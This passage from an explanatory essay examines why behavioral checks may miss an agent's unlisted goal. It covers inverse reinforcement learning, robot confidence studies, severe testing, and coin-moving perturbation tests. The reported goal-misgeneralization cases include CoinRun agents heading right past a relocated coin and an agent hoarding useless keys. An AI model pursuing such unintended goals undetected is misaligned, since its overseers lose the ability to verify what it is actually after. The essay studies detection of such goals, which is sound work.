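An unlisted goal can match one candidate in one environment and a different candidate in another. Suppose a mouse wants to reach a lamp, but the observer's only candidates are "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner". In one maze, the cheese is under the lamp, far from the corner. In a second maze, the lamp is in the corner and the cheese is somewhere else.

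| | First maze | Second maze |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse goes to | the cheese, under the lamp | the corner, under the lamp |
| "Go to the cheese" | fits | fails |
| "Go to the corner" | fails | fits |

An observer who checks each maze separately finds a candidate that explains the behavior well every time. But neither candidate explains the behavior in both mazes, so the alarm sounds if the observer requires one candidate to explain everything. This is joint misfit. The alarm therefore stays silent only if a single candidate matches the unlisted goal across the whole record.

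Joint misfit can reveal a problem even when the list contains every possible reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that receive a bonus for varying their choices, which makes them act much like the noisy-rationality model. They prove that in a single environment, any policy that gives every action some chance is exactly what some reward function predicts:

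f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

f is the reward, π is the observed policy, T is the transition function, and λ is the size of the bonus, which corresponds to 1/β. The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The function v can assign any number to each state. If it assigns zero to all of them, the reward for an action is λ times the logarithm of its probability. With λ = 1, rewards of −0.31 for stepping right and −1.31 for stepping left fit an agent that steps right 73 percent of the time and left 27 percent. In a single environment, an observer who lists every reward function therefore always has a matching candidate, so the alarm is useless.

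With ten states and four actions, a reward function consists of 40 numbers, but a policy has only 30 independent ones, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves ten numbers free, which are the values of v. A second policy, from a different environment, brings the total to 60 independent numbers, which is more than 40 rewards can usually fit. Cao and colleagues show that if the two environments' transition functions or discount factors differ enough, either no reward function explains both policies or exactly one does, apart from an added constant. If none does, the agent isn't pursuing one fixed reward function in the way the model assumes.

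*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that the observer could get the same information from one agent as from several, as long as the environment changes over time and the agent adapts to the changes while keeping the same reward function. The alarm also depends on each candidate goal staying the same from maze to maze. If the list allowed a goal such as "cheese in the first maze and the corner in the second", that goal would match the lamp-seeking mouse's behavior exactly, and the alarm would again fail to sound.

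### Ways around the argument

Accepting more false alarms doesn't help an observer distinguish a missing goal from a candidate that produces exactly the same training behavior. An alarm that always sounds detects every missing goal, but it also sounds for every goal on the list. If the false-alarm rate is 50 percent, the alarm detects the missing goal at most 50 percent of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

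The observer could instead remove "reach the coin" from the list, so that an alarm for a coin-seeker no longer counts as false. The alarm could then sound for wall-seekers, but it would sound equally often for coin-seekers, so the observer could not use it to distinguish the two. Bertanha and Moreira similarly recommend that when a test is impossible, researchers narrow either the hypothesis they are testing or the whole class of models they consider. Either choice needs a justification from outside the data.

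Two goals rarely predict exactly the same probabilities, but a flexible list of candidates can come as close to a match as anyone likes. Bertanha and Moreira trace this problem to a result that Bahadur and Savage published in 1956. Suppose a statistician wants to test whether a population's average is zero, and nearly all its values are close to 5. Another population could be the same except that one value in a million is about −5 million, which makes its average zero. A sample of 1,000 would miss the extreme value 99.9 percent of the time, so no test using a sample that small can reliably tell the two populations apart. A candidate goal that differs from the true one only in extremely rare levels is hard to distinguish from it for the same reason.

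One could also object that an observer can use more than behavior, for example by assuming that simpler goals are more likely. Suppose the observer adds "reach the wall" to the list and considers it three times as plausible as "reach the coin", perhaps because a wall is easier to see. After a thousand training levels, the odds are still three to one, because the runs are equally probable under both goals. The preference may be reasonable, but it rests on a belief about which goals agents tend to acquire, and the runs provide no evidence for that belief.

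The observer could also learn from the training record that the coin was at the wall in every level, and therefore that behavior in those levels cannot separate the two goals. If other agents trained similarly had usually turned out to want the wall, the record would also be evidence about which goal this agent has. Measurements of the agent's internal workings could also differ depending on which goal it has.

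*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) designs tests of whether a robot's goal agrees with a person's, with set limits on how often a test may pass a bad robot or fail a good one. Whether an exact guarantee is possible depends on the kind of evidence the tester can get. Asking only what the robot would do in each state is not enough. The tester must be able to query the robot's reward function or ask which of two trajectories it prefers, and the guarantee then holds if the robot acts optimally for its reward and that reward is a weighted sum of features the tester knows. For example, the tester could ask whether the robot prefers a run that ends at a coin halfway along the level or one that ends at the wall, even if the robot has never seen such a level.

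None of this evidence contradicts the argument, which concerns alarms that use only behavior. The same proof applies to an alarm that uses other evidence too, if each record D includes that evidence along with the runs. Such an alarm can detect the wall-seeker more often than it gives false alarms only if the combined record has different probabilities under the two goals. For example, adding a measurement inside the agent that comes out the same for coin-seekers and wall-seekers would not make the alarm more sensitive.

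## How noise and correlated features hide a goal from a working alarm

A misfit alarm may stay silent even when an unlisted goal predicts different behavior from every candidate. Bobu and colleagues describe an early example with real people in their 2020 paper. Their robot arm detected that a goal was missing from its list, but when people started from a different position, it sometimes misidentified the same goal as a listed one with high confidence.

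### How the robot measures its confidence

The robot represents three features of the path a cup takes: how efficiently the arm moves, how close the cup stays to the table, and how far it stays from a laptop. Each candidate goal weights these features differently. Of the 19 candidates, three use a single feature and 16 combine two or three. A path's cost is the weighted sum of its features, and lower is better. The robot applies the noisy-rationality model to whole paths, so a path's probability is proportional to exp(−β · cost). Bobu and colleagues approximate the set of all possible paths with a sample of 1,500.

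The robot pairs each candidate goal with nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to all 171 pairs and updates these probabilities after each demonstration. The alarm sounds if the most probable β is below a threshold for every candidate. Bobu and colleagues suggest using a few simulated demonstrations to set the threshold, but this doesn't guarantee any particular false-alarm rate.

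For a given candidate, the best-fitting β makes the model's average path cost equal the observed path's cost. β is therefore high when the observed path costs much less than a typical one and near zero when it costs no less. β reflects only how low the cost is, so it can't show why the person chose the path.

### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot's arm by hand, moving a cup of coffee past a laptop from a cupboard shelf to just above a table. The instructions changed, but the robot's three features stayed the same.

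When the instruction was to keep the cup away from the laptop, the correct candidate had a high β in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. In the demonstration that the paper highlights, the most probable β was 100, the highest value available. When all 12 demonstrations were combined, the most probable β fell to about 1 because two people let the cup come too close to the laptop. The robot still identified the right goal, with more certainty than after one demonstration.

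The next instruction was to keep the cup away from the person's own body, but the robot had no feature for that. No candidate explained the demonstrations well, so the robot's belief spread over all the candidates at low values of β. Combining the 12 demonstrations moved even more of that belief to the lowest values, so the alarm worked as intended.

Bobu and colleagues then repeated this instruction with the person starting from a different position. Some people now took routes that kept the cup away from both their body and the laptop. From one of these demonstrations, the robot inferred with high confidence that the goal was to avoid the laptop, because such a path fits that goal well even though the person was not thinking about the laptop.

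Other people took the shortest path that avoided their body, regardless of the laptop. None of the candidates, including the laptop one, could explain these paths, so the robot's confidence was low. With all 12 demonstrations combined, confidence stayed low, although slightly higher for the laptop candidate than for the rest.

The two goals predict different behavior here, so the proof that no alarm can work without divergence doesn't apply. Someone who wants to avoid the laptop would rarely take a route that ignores it. But someone who wants to protect her clothes may happen to take a route that suits both goals, and that demonstration alone gives the robot no reason to doubt the laptop explanation. Combining the demonstrations helped only because some people had taken other routes. If all 12 had avoided the laptop, the robot would have become more certain of the wrong goal.

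### Low confidence with the right goal on the list

The fourth instruction was to keep the cup close to the table. The robot adds up the cup's distance from the table at every point, so the best path lowers the cup immediately and keeps it just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore didn't clearly identify the right candidate, although all 12 together did, with a reasonably high β.

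Low confidence can thus come from a wrong model of how people move, and Bobu and colleagues concede that their method cannot distinguish this from a missing goal. Skalse and Abate prove that the noisy-rationality model tolerates few such errors, even if the observer knows the agent's whole policy. An observer who assumes the wrong β can still recover how the agent ranks all policies, but any other error removes that guarantee. The observer can still recover which policies are best if the agent takes its best actions most often. People who usually lower the cup gradually don't meet even this condition.

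The robot can also learn from a push while it is moving. It compares the effort of the push with the least effort that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. A push straight down efficiently brings the cup closer to the table, so it leads to a high β, while a mostly sideways push leads to a low one.

In the corrections study mentioned earlier, Bobu and colleagues found a statistically significant gap in β between pushes about listed features and pushes about unlisted ones (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). If the list made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in fewer than two of every thousand such studies.

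This result concerns averages, and the study didn't test correlated features separately. A person who pushes the arm straight down to keep the cup away from a lamp would look just like one who wants the cup near the table. Still, in another study with 12 participants, a robot that learned less from pushes with a low estimated β made significantly smaller errors when the feature was missing from its list. The method made no significant difference when the feature was on the list.

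### Mixtures that imitate a missing feature

A weighted mixture of listed features can fit behavior that none of them explains alone. Suppose a cup can take three routes, and a person always chooses the middle one because it is the farthest from her body. The robot knows only about the laptop and the table:

| Route | Laptop cost | Table cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, far from the laptop | 0 | 4 | 4 |
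| Middle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Low, close to the laptop | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If the only candidates are "avoid the laptop" and "stay near the table", the best-fitting β is about 0.27 for both, which could be low enough to set off the alarm. At that β, the middle route has a probability of 36 percent under either goal, barely more than the 33 percent expected from random choice.

Now suppose the robot adds a candidate that gives both features a weight of 0.71, which keeps the weight vector the same length as before. Under this candidate, the middle route scores best and has a probability of 97 percent at β = 3. The alarm does not go off, although the person cares about neither the laptop nor the table.

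### Behavior written off as noise

A candidate goal can seem adequate without fitting every choice, because the exceptions can be treated as mistakes. Suppose a person chooses between two routes 20 times, and the only candidate is "avoid the laptop", which always scores the route farther from the laptop one point higher. The person really wants to keep the cup away from her body. In 18 trials, the same route is best for both goals. In the other two, she stands on the other side of the table, so she chooses the route near the laptop.

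In the noisy-rationality model, the agent takes the better of two routes with probability 1/(1 + e^−β). The best fit to 18 choices out of 20 is a probability of 90 percent, so β is ln 9, or about 2.2. Simulated sets of 20 choices then contain 18 laptop-avoiding choices on average, so a check that counts these choices shows a perfect match. The same would be true with 180 choices out of 200, because the real difference between the goals appears in the model only as a 10 percent error rate.

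Yet the data contain evidence of the missing goal. If "avoid the body" were on the list, it could give the whole sequence of choices a probability close to 1, while "avoid the laptop" gives it only 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1² = 0.0015. The two exceptions also occur in the only two trials in which the person stood elsewhere, and two random mistakes would fall on those trials only once in 190 times.

Comparing the error rates for the two positions could therefore catch the problem. But the observer would first have to think to record where the person stood, and an observer who had thought of that might well have already listed the person's body as a feature. Setting the threshold above 2.2 would also set off the alarm, but it would do so just as readily for people who do want to avoid the laptop and make a mistake one time in ten.

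### The cost of a longer list

A longer list of candidates is more likely to include the true goal. But if the true goal is still missing, a longer list is more likely to contain another candidate that fits the agent's behavior by accident. Bobu and colleagues concede that with a flexible enough list, some candidate may always explain a single demonstration.

Suppose each listed feature has an independent 10 percent chance of fitting a demonstration that the person gave for another reason. With three features, at least one fits 27 percent of the time. With 20 features, this rises to 88 percent.

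More demonstrations help if they are varied. With 20 features and three demonstrations in unrelated settings, the chance that some feature fits all three is about 2 percent. If all three demonstrations follow the same route in the same room, the chance stays at 88 percent. The more features the robot considers, the more it needs the diverse input that Bobu and colleagues call for.

At the extreme, the list of candidates contains every possible reward function. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a one-line proof that any policy is then optimal for some candidate. That candidate gives 0 points for every action the policy sometimes takes and −1 for every other action. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, it is the only optimal policy for this reward, so the reward predicts exactly what the observer saw, unlike the all-zero reward, which permits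 any behavior. This result is the perfect-agent counterpart of Cao and colleagues' result about noisy agents in a single environment.

### Newer work on missing and neglected features

The experiments by Bobu and colleagues were small, with simple movements, a few features and a dozen people at a time. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) ran into the same problem with correlated features in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. They trained four models on demonstrations of a robot arm moving away from a laptop with a cup beside it. None learned that the laptop was what mattered, and all four penalized the area where the laptop and cup had originally stood. When they moved the laptop instead of the arm, one model learned roughly the right feature. They made all the demonstrations themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how other people would teach the robot.

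*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which an object's size and color always go together in the examples a person compares. A model can then predict every preference from color even though the person cares only about size. Its training error is zero, so a misfit alarm does not go off.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features that a person neglected while teaching. A feature usually varies little between demonstrations if the person controls it carefully, and their method relies on this. They give each feature i its own βᵢ, so the probability of a path depends on the product of βᵢ and the feature's weight. If the product is zero, the robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the feature (zero weight) or cares but wasn't paying attention to it (zero βᵢ). The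 robot therefore names the feature and asks for new demonstrations.

In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the same researchers had the robot ask people to choose between two paths instead. In simulations, the reward after five questions was 13 percent higher on average than with the standard method. Both methods start from a list of features, so they can find a listed feature that the person neglected but not an unlisted one. The earlier paper also assumes that features vary independently once the robot knows which ones the person attended to, but Merker and colleagues admit that real features are often correlated.

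*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a system that can add features to the list. If a person tells the robot not to spill coffee on her laptop, a language model judges whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, it proposes a new feature and writes code to measure it. The system detects the gap from what the person says rather than from a poor fit, so it can add a feature even when the existing ones explain her movements perfectly. An observer who can only watch an agent receives no such complaints.

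## What a silent alarm is evidence of

When a misfit alarm stays silent, the observer wants to know how reassuring that is. The answer depends on how often the alarm would also have stayed silent if the agent's goal were missing from the list. A likelihood ratio compares that chance with the chance of silence when the goal is on the list:

likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

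The new odds of an unlisted goal are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, while a ratio close to 0 almost rules out an unlisted goal.

Suppose an observer checks 1,000 agents, 200 of which have unlisted goals, and the false-alarm rate is 5 percent. The alarm then stays silent for 760 of the 800 agents with listed goals. The number of silent cases among the other 200 depends on the alarm's sensitivity:

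| Sensitivity | Silent, goal unlisted | Silent, goal listed | Share of silent cases with an unlisted goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 760 | 20% |
| 10% | 180 | 760 | 19% |
| 50% | 100 | 760 | 12% |
| 90% | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |

At a sensitivity of 5 percent, the observer learns nothing from silence, and at 10 percent she learns very little. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1 percent barely helps, because at a sensitivity of 10 percent, 18.5 percent of the silent cases would still have an unlisted goal. An observer who reports only the false-alarm rate therefore omits the sensitivity, which matters most.

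The sensitivity in the table is an average over unlisted goals, so it can be high even if the alarm almost never detects some of them. Suppose 180 of the 200 agents with unlisted goals have the goal of staying near the start and always set off the alarm, while the other 20 have the goal of reaching the wall and set it off as rarely as coin-seekers do. The average sensitivity is 90.5 percent, and 2.4 percent of the silent cases have an unlisted goal. These are all wall-seekers, so a second silent check on new training runs leaves the figure at 2.4 percent. If each check instead had an independent 90 percent chance of detecting any unlisted goal, the second silence would have cut the figure from 2.6 to 0.3 percent.

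### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo judges test results without needing a prior probability. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), she holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim fits the data and would probably have fitted worse if it were false. She calls such a test severe.

Mayo (2018) compares two exams in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*. Of the students who know less than 90 percent of the material, one exam fails 99 percent and the other only 40 percent. A pass on the stricter exam is good evidence that a student knows the material, but a pass on the easier one is weak evidence because 60 percent of the ill-prepared students also pass. If a test would pass a claim whether or not it was true, Mayo calls the result "bad evidence, no test".

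Severity belongs to a particular claim, so the same silent alarm can test one claim well and another badly. Suppose the observer in the coin game lists "reach the coin" and "go right", and the alarm stays silent over a hundred training runs:

| Claim | An agent for which the claim is false | Would the alarm probably have sounded? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes to the right-hand end of the training levels | One that wants to stay near the start | Yes |
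| The agent's goal is on the list | One that wants to reach the wall | No |
| The agent wants the coin | One that wants to go right | No |

The runs severely test only the claim about where the agent goes. The other claims may still be true, and the observer may have good reasons to believe them. Mayo points out that physicists hadn't tested well for the Higgs particle until around 2012, but they considered it probable long before then. The silent alarm, however, is not a reason to believe that the agent wants the coin.

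Severity is also stricter than an average. Mayo requires it to be high against every alternative, so a test that misses even one possible goal is not severe. In the example with 180 agents near the start and 20 wall-seekers, silence reduces the probability of an unlisted goal from 20 to 2.4 percent. Yet the severity of the test for "the goal is on the list" is only 5 percent, because the alarm would sound for a wall-seeker only 5 percent of the time. The 2.4 percent figure is useful to someone who trusts the assumption that wall-seekers are rare, while the 5 percent applies however common they are.

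### Alternatives that nobody has written down

Calculating sensitivity requires an alternative. In a medical trial, the alternatives are easy to list because they are different sizes of the same effect. Mayo discusses a trial of birth-control pills in which 9 of about 5,000 treated women and 8 of about 5,000 untreated women developed a blood-clotting disorder. The difference was far from statistically significant, but this doesn't show the pill is harmless. Mayo's rule is to add two standard deviations to the observed difference and rule out only larger increases. The limit here is about nine extra cases per 5,000 women, so the trial is good evidence against an increase that would more than double the risk, but not against a smaller one.

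Unlisted goals don't lie along a scale like this. We can calculate how sensitive the alarm is to "reach the wall" because we have described that goal, but an observer who had thought of it could have put it on the list.

The philosopher John Earman raised a similar objection to severity. In 1919, astronomers measured how much the sun bends starlight and found roughly what Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted. Earman objected that physicists had no grounds for confidence that no other theory in the vast space of unexplored ones made the same prediction. Mayo replies that the measurement tested claims about how much light bends, not the whole theory, and that a rival theory predicting the same bending agrees with those claims. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) describes the test as one of whether the deflection was more than 0.87 arcseconds, which is half of Einstein's value and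 the amount expected from Newton's theory, so the only alternatives were smaller deflections.

This reply works by narrowing the claim. In the coin game, for example, the runs test where the agent goes but not what it wants. The reply can't support the claim that the candidate set is complete, because that claim is about the unexplored goals themselves. Mayo requires a hypothesis and its alternative to cover all the possibilities within a statistical model, and she leaves the model's own assumptions to separate checks. A misfit alarm is such a check, but the observer doesn't know how sensitive it is to goals outside the model.

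In an exchange with Mayo, the philosopher Alan Chalmers objected that severe tests could never support a theory, because a theory always goes beyond the evidence and could be wrong in ways nobody has tested. Mayo answered that a severe test need not be infallible. That answer is fair when a test would catch most errors and miss a few. But on the coin game's training levels, the alarm is no more likely to sound for an agent that seeks the wall than for one that seeks the coin, so an observer can worry about the wall without demanding infallibility.

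### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

The worry about missing explanations is much older than goal inference. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that besides two conflicting hypotheses that fit the known facts, there are probably a thousand more that our minds are "unfitted to conceive". The entry's author, the philosopher Kyle Stanford, has turned this worry into an argument about science in general.

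Evidence underdetermines a theory when it supports a rival equally well. The underdetermination is permanent if no possible observation could distinguish the two. For example, Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. Underdetermination is transient if later evidence could distinguish the theories. The representational unidentifiability described earlier is permanent, and the experimental kind is transient.

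Stanford (2001), in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, argues that philosophers have worried too much about permanent underdetermination. General recipes for building an undetectable rival to any theory yield only familiar skeptical scenarios, such as a powerful being who makes the theory look true. The convincing scientific examples are too few to support a general conclusion. But transient underdetermination is just as damaging if it recurs, because scientists then face a good rival every time they decide whether to believe a theory.

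In Stanford's view, history shows that scientists repeatedly fail to think of theories that their evidence supports. In mechanics, Aristotle's theory gave way to Descartes's, then Newton's, then modern physics. Each time, the evidence for the old theory also supported its eventual successor, which nobody had yet thought of. Stanford infers that today's theories probably have unconceived rivals too. He calls this the "New Induction" and admits that the historical evidence for it is fallible.

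The wall is a temporary problem because a level with the coin halfway along would show whether the agent wants the wall or the coin. Suppose the observer runs that level and the agent stops at the coin. This rules out the wall, but the agent might want any round object, or anything yellow. If the observer hasn't thought of those goals, she is in the same position as before, with a different goal missing from her candidates.

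### Objections and replies

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that two theories can be empirically equivalent only relative to the current state of knowledge. According to Stanford's entry, they noted that new instruments change what scientists can observe, and that the auxiliary assumptions needed to get predictions from a theory also change. In the coin game, an observer might discover that the agent can see coins only from close up. Given that limit, a coin-seeker would hesitate at the start of a level while a wall-seeker would set off at once, so the two goals would predict different behavior in the same training levels.

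One reply is to compare whole systems of belief, including their auxiliary assumptions. Another is that a theory needs only to have some rival whenever scientists must decide what to believe, and it doesn't have to be the same rival each time. Laudan and Leplin's point therefore bears mainly on permanent underdetermination, while Stanford's argument needs only the transient kind. Their point does give the observer a reason to keep looking for better measurements, but the silence so far is evidence only about what her existing instruments and assumptions could detect.

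Laudan and Leplin also argued that two theories with the same consequences can differ in how well the evidence supports them, for instance because only one follows from a broader, well-supported theory. An observer could likewise have reason to favor "reach the coin" from what they know about other agents, but the silent alarm does not strengthen that reason.

Philip Kitcher thinks scientists needn't doubt a theory until someone produces a serious rival. Stanford answers that a record of overlooked rivals is evidence that more will turn up, even if nobody can name them now. The strength of that record is disputed. Frost-Arnold objects in *Should a historically motivated anti-realist be a Stanfordite?* that Stanford can't use many of the strongest historical cases, because scientists had already conceived of the theory that later won, or had not reached the old theory by eliminating alternatives.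 Chakravartty (2008) argues that a good answer to the older "pessimistic induction", which infers from past theories' failures that present ones will fail too, would also work against Stanford's version. He suggests that a more selective belief, limited to parts of theories, may survive both arguments. Juha Saatsi doubts that Stanford's argument is new, according to the summary of his criticism in *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023).

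The larger problem for an observer of agents is that the history of physics provides little evidence of how often a list of goals is incomplete. A more relevant record would show how often earlier candidate sets for similar agents turned out to lack the true goal. A rate of one in five would support the 20 percent prior used above, but even that could be too low, because the record would leave out undiscovered omissions.

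### Why a catch-all has no likelihood

An observer can add a "none of the above" entry to the list, which statisticians and philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis, and give it a prior probability. In a discussion from 1962, reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician George Barnard argued that probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possible hypothesis, and that nobody can list all the hypotheses. Assigning probabilities therefore requires a catch-all, but comparing the likelihoods of two hypotheses does not.

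Setting a prior is the easy part. To update it, the observer needs the probability of the record D under the catch-all, which is an average over the goals gᵢ it contains:

P(D | catch-all) = Σ wᵢ · P(D | gᵢ)

The weight wᵢ is the probability of goal gᵢ given that the true goal is unlisted. The observer has neither the weights nor the goals' predictions, because nobody has described the goals. If nearly all the weight is on "reach the wall", the catch-all predicts a hundred finishes at the right-hand end about as well as "reach the coin" does. If nearly all of it is on "stay near the start", the same record is practically impossible under the catch-all. Wesley Salmon, whom Mayo quotes, said that finding the probability of the evidence under the catch-all would require us to "predict the future course of the history of science".

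If the observer gives every possible record the same probability, she has only added the hypothesis that the agent acts at random.

She could instead estimate the average from the few unlisted goals she finds most plausible. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, warn that very implausible alternatives sometimes matter too. Suppose the catch-all has a prior of 20 percent, and 19 of those points are for goals that make the record 10,000 times less probable than "reach the coin" does. The remaining point is for "reach the wall", which makes the record as probable as "reach the coin" does. If she left out the wall because its prior is only 1 percent, her estimate of the catch-all's likelihood would be about 500 times too small.

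Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, propose giving the catch-all a whole set of probability assignments instead of one. When someone thinks of a new theory, they split the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all, and the old theories keep their relative probabilities. If an alarm has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the prior probability of an unlisted goal is 20 percent, and the alarm's unknown sensitivity can be anything from 0 to 100 percent, then the probability of an unlisted goal after silence is anywhere between 0 and 21 percent. This range allows for a missing goal, but it is too wide to make silence reassuring.

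### What an observer can report instead

An observer can sometimes rule out a whole class of goals without listing its members. Mayo gives the example of Jean Perrin's work on Brownian motion, the jittery movement of tiny particles in a liquid. Perrin argued that any cause outside the liquid would make the particles move in a coordinated pattern. His experiments would almost certainly have detected such a pattern, and he found none.

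The same can be done for goals if the observer defines the class by behavior. Suppose an agent with either listed goal has an accident in 4 percent of training runs and otherwise finishes at the right-hand end. The alarm sounds if ten or more of a hundred runs finish elsewhere, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.7 percent. Its sensitivity is then as follows:

| Unlisted goal | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
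| One that makes 20% of runs finish elsewhere | 99.8% |
| One that makes 15% of runs finish elsewhere | 94% |
| One that makes 10% of runs finish elsewhere | 55% |
| "Reach the wall" | 0.7% |

The alarm would therefore have at least a 94 percent chance of detecting any goal that makes at least 15 percent of runs finish elsewhere, including goals nobody has thought of. These goals don't include "reach the wall" or any other goal that takes the agent to the same place.

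The observer should also describe the environments, and preferably publish the levels or the program that generated them. If someone later suggests "reach the wall" as a candidate goal, anyone can then check whether the old levels could have distinguished it from the coin goal. They could not check this from the statement "no misfit was found" alone.

A careful report of a silent alarm in the coin game could read:

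The agent completed 100 runs, each in a new level from the training generator. In every level, the coin was next to the wall at the right-hand end. The candidate goals were "reach the coin" and "go right". The alarm sounds if ten or more runs finish away from the right-hand end; four did, so it stayed silent. Its false-alarm rate is 0.7 percent. It has at least a 94 percent chance of detecting any goal that makes 15 percent or more of such runs finish elsewhere, so its silence divides the odds of each such goal by at least 18. The alarm cannot distinguish "reach the coin" from "reach the wall", or from any other goal that predicts the same behavior in these levels, so its silence leaves the odds between them unchanged. These runs do not show where the agent would go if the coin were somewhere else.

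## Perturbations that separate what training kept together

An observer who wants to know whether an agent is after the coin can put the coin somewhere else. This is an example of a perturbation, a deliberate change to an environment that separates features which occurred together in training. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the features that coincided in training. In CoinRun, these are the coin, the wall and the right-hand end of the level.
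2. Change one feature and hold the others fixed, for example by moving the coin halfway along the level.
3. Write down what each candidate goal predicts, before running the agent.
4. Check that the agent is still competent, for example that it still avoids enemies and obstacles.
5. Run the agent many times and compare its behavior with the predictions.

The predictions for three candidate goals are as follows:

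| Level | "Reach the coin" | "Go right" | "Reach the wall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training level | Goes to the right-hand end | Goes to the right-hand end | Goes to the right-hand end |
| Coin moved halfway | Stops at the coin | Goes to the right-hand end | Goes to the right-hand end |
| Coin moved halfway, wall permeable | Stops at the coin | Passes through the wall | Stays at the wall |

When Langosco and colleagues tested their agents with the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. This was among the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal its designer didn't intend.

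If the agent still goes right after the coin is moved, that counts against "reach the coin", but it doesn't distinguish "go right" from "reach the wall" because the wall is still at the right-hand end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent in a coin experiment of this kind as going to the coin's original location. The goal of reaching that location also fits the moved-coin test, since the location is next to the wall.

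### A wall the agent can pass through

To tell these goals apart, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the end wall. The test works only if the coin is out of the agent's path, because touching a coin at the wall would end the run. An agent whose goal was the wall, or the coin's old location beside it, should have stayed there or come back. Instead, in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

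An agent that only wanted to touch the wall once might also leave afterwards, since it would have nothing left to do. But it would have no reason to leave in the same direction 114 times in a row, so "go right" is the best of these explanations.

The agent's internal workings suggested a different goal. Its network has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Training uses these estimates to improve the actor. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, and the agent then walked through it. Someone who inferred the goal from the critic would have chosen "reach the wall" and failed to predict that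 the agent would keep going.

### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin still often runs into it, because the coin may lie on its route. The goal "go right" therefore predicts that the agent will collect some share of the coins, and the observer needs to know how large that share is.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a trained agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right collected the coin in 55.50 percent, so the agent's success rate is little evidence that it wanted the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think the remaining 3.63 points may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also saw it jump endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind the agent.

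The simple program differs from the trained agent in skill as well as goal. A better baseline uses the same agent and makes the coin invisible. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization*, where they replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. Their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not they could see the coin, so they probably collected coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues also calculated an invisible-coin baseline, but their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than it predicted, so the coin may have attracted them slightly.

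"Reach the coin" needs a baseline too, because an agent that wants the coin can still die or get stuck. When Armstrong and colleagues trained another agent to seek moved coins, it collected 71.70 percent of them. In a test of 100 levels, chance would typically shift such rates by about five points, so the observer could usually tell 72 percent from 55, but not 59 from 55.

### Separating the features during training

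A designer can also separate the features before the agent has settled on a goal. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last 20 percent of each level, and their agents then also went for coins in the rest of the level.

A little variety in training isn't always enough to separate two goals. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers instead placed the cheese at varying positions around the corner during training, the mouse kept relying on the location until the region of possible positions was quite large.

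Longer episodes can also separate features that occurred together in training. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. The agents could pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact but earn no reward themselves. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so shields were almost always useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters, but those trained on short episodes still collected shields when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

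A longer episode changes more than the number of monsters, however. The agent may also be carrying more shields and have fewer apples nearby. To test only the effect of the monsters, an observer could start a new episode without monsters.

In the keys-and-chests experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent usually collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying. An observer might have listed "collect keys" as a candidate goal, but probably not "reach anything that looks like a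 key".

### Rats that go to a place or make a turn

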